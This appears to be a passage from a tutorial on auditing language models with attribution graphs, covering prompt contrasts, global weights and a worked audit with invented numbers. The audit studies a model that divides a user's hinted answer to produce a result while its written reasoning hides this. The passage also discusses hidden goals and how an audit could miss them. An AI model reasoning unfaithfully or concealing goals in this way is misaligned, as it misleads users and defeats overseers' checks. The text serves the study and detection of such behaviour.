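A better method is to subtract the scores first and then decide how large a difference would be surprising. *Mapping DNA damage‐dependent genetic interactions in yeast* divides each difference by its estimated error and compares it with the differences among pairs of genes that should not interact. By this test, an average of 9 percent of gene pairs differed between any two conditions. *Large-scale mapping of environmental-genetic interactions* studies human cells treated with a drug and keeps a difference only if it is more than five standard deviations from the differences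 in control pairs, which combine a real gene with a guide that targets nothing.

### Contrasting prompts

For a language model, each prompt is a condition, and an auditor can build a differential network from two prompts that differ in one respect. The edge weights are exact, so there is no measurement error to estimate. But they also change with irrelevant details of wording, and the auditor needs to know by how much. Pairs of prompts that differ only in such details can play the part of the biologists' control pairs:

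*z* = (*A*₁ − *A*₂) / SD

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the weights of an edge on the two prompts, and SD is the standard deviation of the differences between control pairs.

Suppose the SD is 0.4 and the pruning cutoff is 0.5. An edge that falls from 1.8 with a hint to 0.2 without one has a *z* of 4. An edge that falls from 0.52 to 0.48 has a *z* of only 0.1, although it appears in only one of the two pruned graphs. The subtraction should therefore use the unpruned graphs, with a weight of zero for any edge whose source or target feature is inactive. The prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each feature has an obvious counterpart.

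Subtraction removes everything the two prompts have in common, which can include what the auditor is looking for. The main bias feature in the hidden-goal model was active on all 100 dialogues. Comparing a dialogue about poems to one about soup might have cancelled it out, but comparing dialogues to plain text made it obvious. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for should therefore use several kinds of contrast, including a comparison with text that isn't in the assistant format.

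### Averaged graphs and global weights

Averaging graphs over many prompts gives a more general picture, but it hides rare mechanisms. An edge with a weight of 3 on one prompt in 100 and 0 on the rest has the same average as an edge with a weight of 0.03 on every prompt. The rare, strong edge may matter more to an auditor, so a summary should also give the share of prompts on which each edge is active and its average weight on those prompts.

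Global weights describe how strongly two features connect regardless of the prompt. The simplest kind is the virtual weight along the residual stream, but it suffers from interference, the large weights between features that are never active together. Luscombe and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by using gene activity to select edges from a fixed map. Ameisen and colleagues correct the virtual weight *V* between a source *s* and a target *t* with a measure of how active the two features are together:

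TWERA = *V*(*s*→*t*) × E[*a*(*s*) *a*(*t*)] / E[*a*(*t*)]

The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. E is an average over a large body of text, and *a* is a feature's activation. The fraction is thus the average activation of the source, with more weight given to places where the target is strongly active. These invented numbers show what the correction does:

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
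|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, never active with the target | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Related to the target | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Active almost everywhere, barely connected | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Inhibitor that switches the target off | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The correction correctly removes the unrelated feature. But it ranks the barely connected feature first, and Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had a large TWERA. It also removes the inhibitor, since a feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time as it. This is a serious problem for an audit because a model might hide something by suppressing the features that would reveal it. The formula also leaves out connections that run through attention.

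An alternative is to include only features active on one narrow kind of task. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept features active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense, such as one from features for "6 + 9" to features for saying a number that ends in 5. This worked because they could list every sum in their range, which isn't possible for situations in which a model might deceive someone. Global weights are therefore more useful for suggesting prompts to test than for showing what a model will generally do.

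### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model works backwards from users' hints on the cosine problem. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Before making any graphs, the auditor writes down the claim that the model gets its cosine by dividing the user's answer by 5, while its written reasoning presents the number as the result of a calculation. The auditor also writes down that the claim fails if the written value follows the user's answer on fewer than half of the prompts, or if perturbing the supposed path has no more effect than perturbing control features.

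The auditor writes ten wordings of the problem and combines each with a suggested answer of 1, 2, 3 or 4. Two sets of contrast prompts use the same four numbers.

| How the prompt uses the number | Model writes the number divided by 5 |
|---|---|
| The user suggests it as the answer | 37 of 40 |
| The user mentions it as a house number | 10 of 40 |
| The user suggests it as the answer to 5 × √0.49 | 1 of 40 |

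The ten matches with house numbers are what we would expect from a model that always writes 0.8, since a quarter of the prompts contain a 4. The correct answer to the square root problem is 3.5, so every suggestion there is wrong, and the model ignores nearly all of them. It seems to follow hints only when it can't do the calculation. When the auditor changes the multiplier from 5 to 8 and the user still suggests 4, the model writes 0.5 on nine of the ten wordings, which shows that it uses the multiplier as well as the hint.

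The auditor graphs the prompts with a hint of 3, where working backwards gives 0.6 and an honest estimate would give 0.8. For nine of the ten wordings, error nodes supply 14 to 26 percent of the input to the important nodes. For the tenth, which has unusual spelling, they supply 48 percent. This exceeds the auditor's preset limit of 30 percent, so the tenth counts as unresolved.

The auditor then mixes the 60 real features with 20 from unrelated graphs and asks two colleagues, who know the prompt but not the claim, to group them. One makes a group called "dividing by five" and the other makes one called "three fifths". The two groups share seven features, none from the unrelated graphs, and the auditor uses only these seven.

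Next, the auditor prunes each of the nine graphs at nine settings, because Mahale found that analysts' settings alone could change the statement a company would give a regulator. A path from the user's 3 through the seven features to "6" appears in 74 of the 81 pruned graphs. The seven graphs without the path were all pruned at the strictest node threshold. With a retrained transcoder and features matched by the colleagues' written descriptions, the path appears in 66 of 81 graphs. It appears in 4 of the 81 graphs for house numbers.

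The perturbations follow the protocol for testing a graph. Reversing the seven features lowers the lead of "6" over the next most likely digit by an average of 2.6 logits. The auditor does the same with 200 sets of seven control features, matched for layer, position, activation and size of change. Their average effect is 0.4 logits, and only 3 sets have an effect of 2.6 or more. When attention is free to change, the effect of reversing the seven features is still 2.2 logits, so changes in attention offset little of it.

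A second perturbation tests a more specific prediction. The auditor replaces the features for the user's 3 with features for a 2, which should make the model write 0.4. The model writes 0.4 on seven of the nine wordings, and never does when the auditor makes the same change to a house number. This is better evidence than the first perturbation, because many kinds of damage could make "6" less likely, but few would produce the one wrong answer the claim predicts.

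Finally, two readers check the model's reasoning on the nine wordings. The model does not write for any of them that it used the user's answer. If it had written "you got 3, so the cosine must be 0.6", the mechanism would be the same, but the reasoning would describe it accurately.

The auditor can now report:

On nine of ten wordings of this problem, the model derived its value for the cosine at least partly by dividing the user's suggested answer by 5. Its written reasoning did not mention this. We could not trace the mechanism on the tenth wording. We did not test why the model used the suggestion, or whether it does so on other kinds of problems it can't solve.

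The qualifier "at least partly" is needed because the graph contains error nodes and other paths to the answer. Concluding that "the model reasons dishonestly" would go beyond the evidence, because the audit covered one kind of problem and did not examine intent.

### Results that would sink the claim

Suppose the model had written 0.8 on 36 of the 40 prompts, whatever the user suggested. The claim would be false, even if the graph for a hint of 4 contained a clear path through "4 / 5 → 0.8". The model would probably have been estimating the cosine or repeating a default guess while the division features were also active. An auditor who tested only a hint of 4 would miss this, because both explanations predict 0.8.

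The perturbations could fail less decisively. Suppose the written value followed the hint on 37 of 40 prompts, but reversing the seven features lowered the lead of "6" by 0.5 logits, about the same as the controls. The auditor could still conclude that the model depends on the hint, because changing the hint changes the answer, but would have to withdraw the claim about the path. The model may use another route or have a backup that takes over. The auditor could then report that the reasoning doesn't mention the hint's influence, but not that the model divided by 5.

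### Why finding no deceptive feature proves little

An auditor may also report finding no deception features. This is weak evidence, partly because misleading reasoning need not involve them. In the cosine case, the important features were for numbers and division, so a search for features labelled "deception" could have found nothing, even though Haiku's reasoning misrepresented how it got the answer. In the Opus 4.6 case, deception features were active, but the graph showed a more innocent explanation for the false number.

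A relevant feature can also be missing from the graph because the transcoder never learned it, because it acts through attention, or because something has suppressed it.

An audit is also limited by the prompts it covers. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 100 prompts has a 90 percent chance of missing it. An auditor would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of including at least one case, and would still have to recognise it. Anthropic's interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating Opus 4.6. The company thinks this would probably have revealed a misaligned goal that was active in many contexts, but probably not one active only in contexts the researchers didn't study.

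How much a negative result should reassure anyone depends on how often the method finds a hidden goal that is really there. If *p* is the probability of such a goal before the audit and *s* is the method's success rate, the probability after an audit that finds nothing is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

assuming that the method never raises a false alarm. Take an initial probability of 10 percent. A method that finds 95 percent of hidden goals would lower it to 0.6 percent. At 58 percent, the rate of the best tool in AuditBench, it would fall only to 4.5 percent. On the hardest AuditBench models, the average success rate was 22 percent, which would leave it at 8 percent. These rates are only a rough guide, because the AuditBench agent knew that there was something to find and had ten guesses.

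AuditBench reports no comparable success rate for attribution graphs, and Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a problem using their method would be only a very modest reason to think a model safe. Auditors can measure the rate for their own method by planting goals in copies of the model and having colleagues audit those copies along with some harmless ones, without knowing which is which. The auditors could then report, for example, that they found nothing on 3,000 prompts of a stated kind, using a method that had found 14 of 20 planted goals and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 harmless copies.
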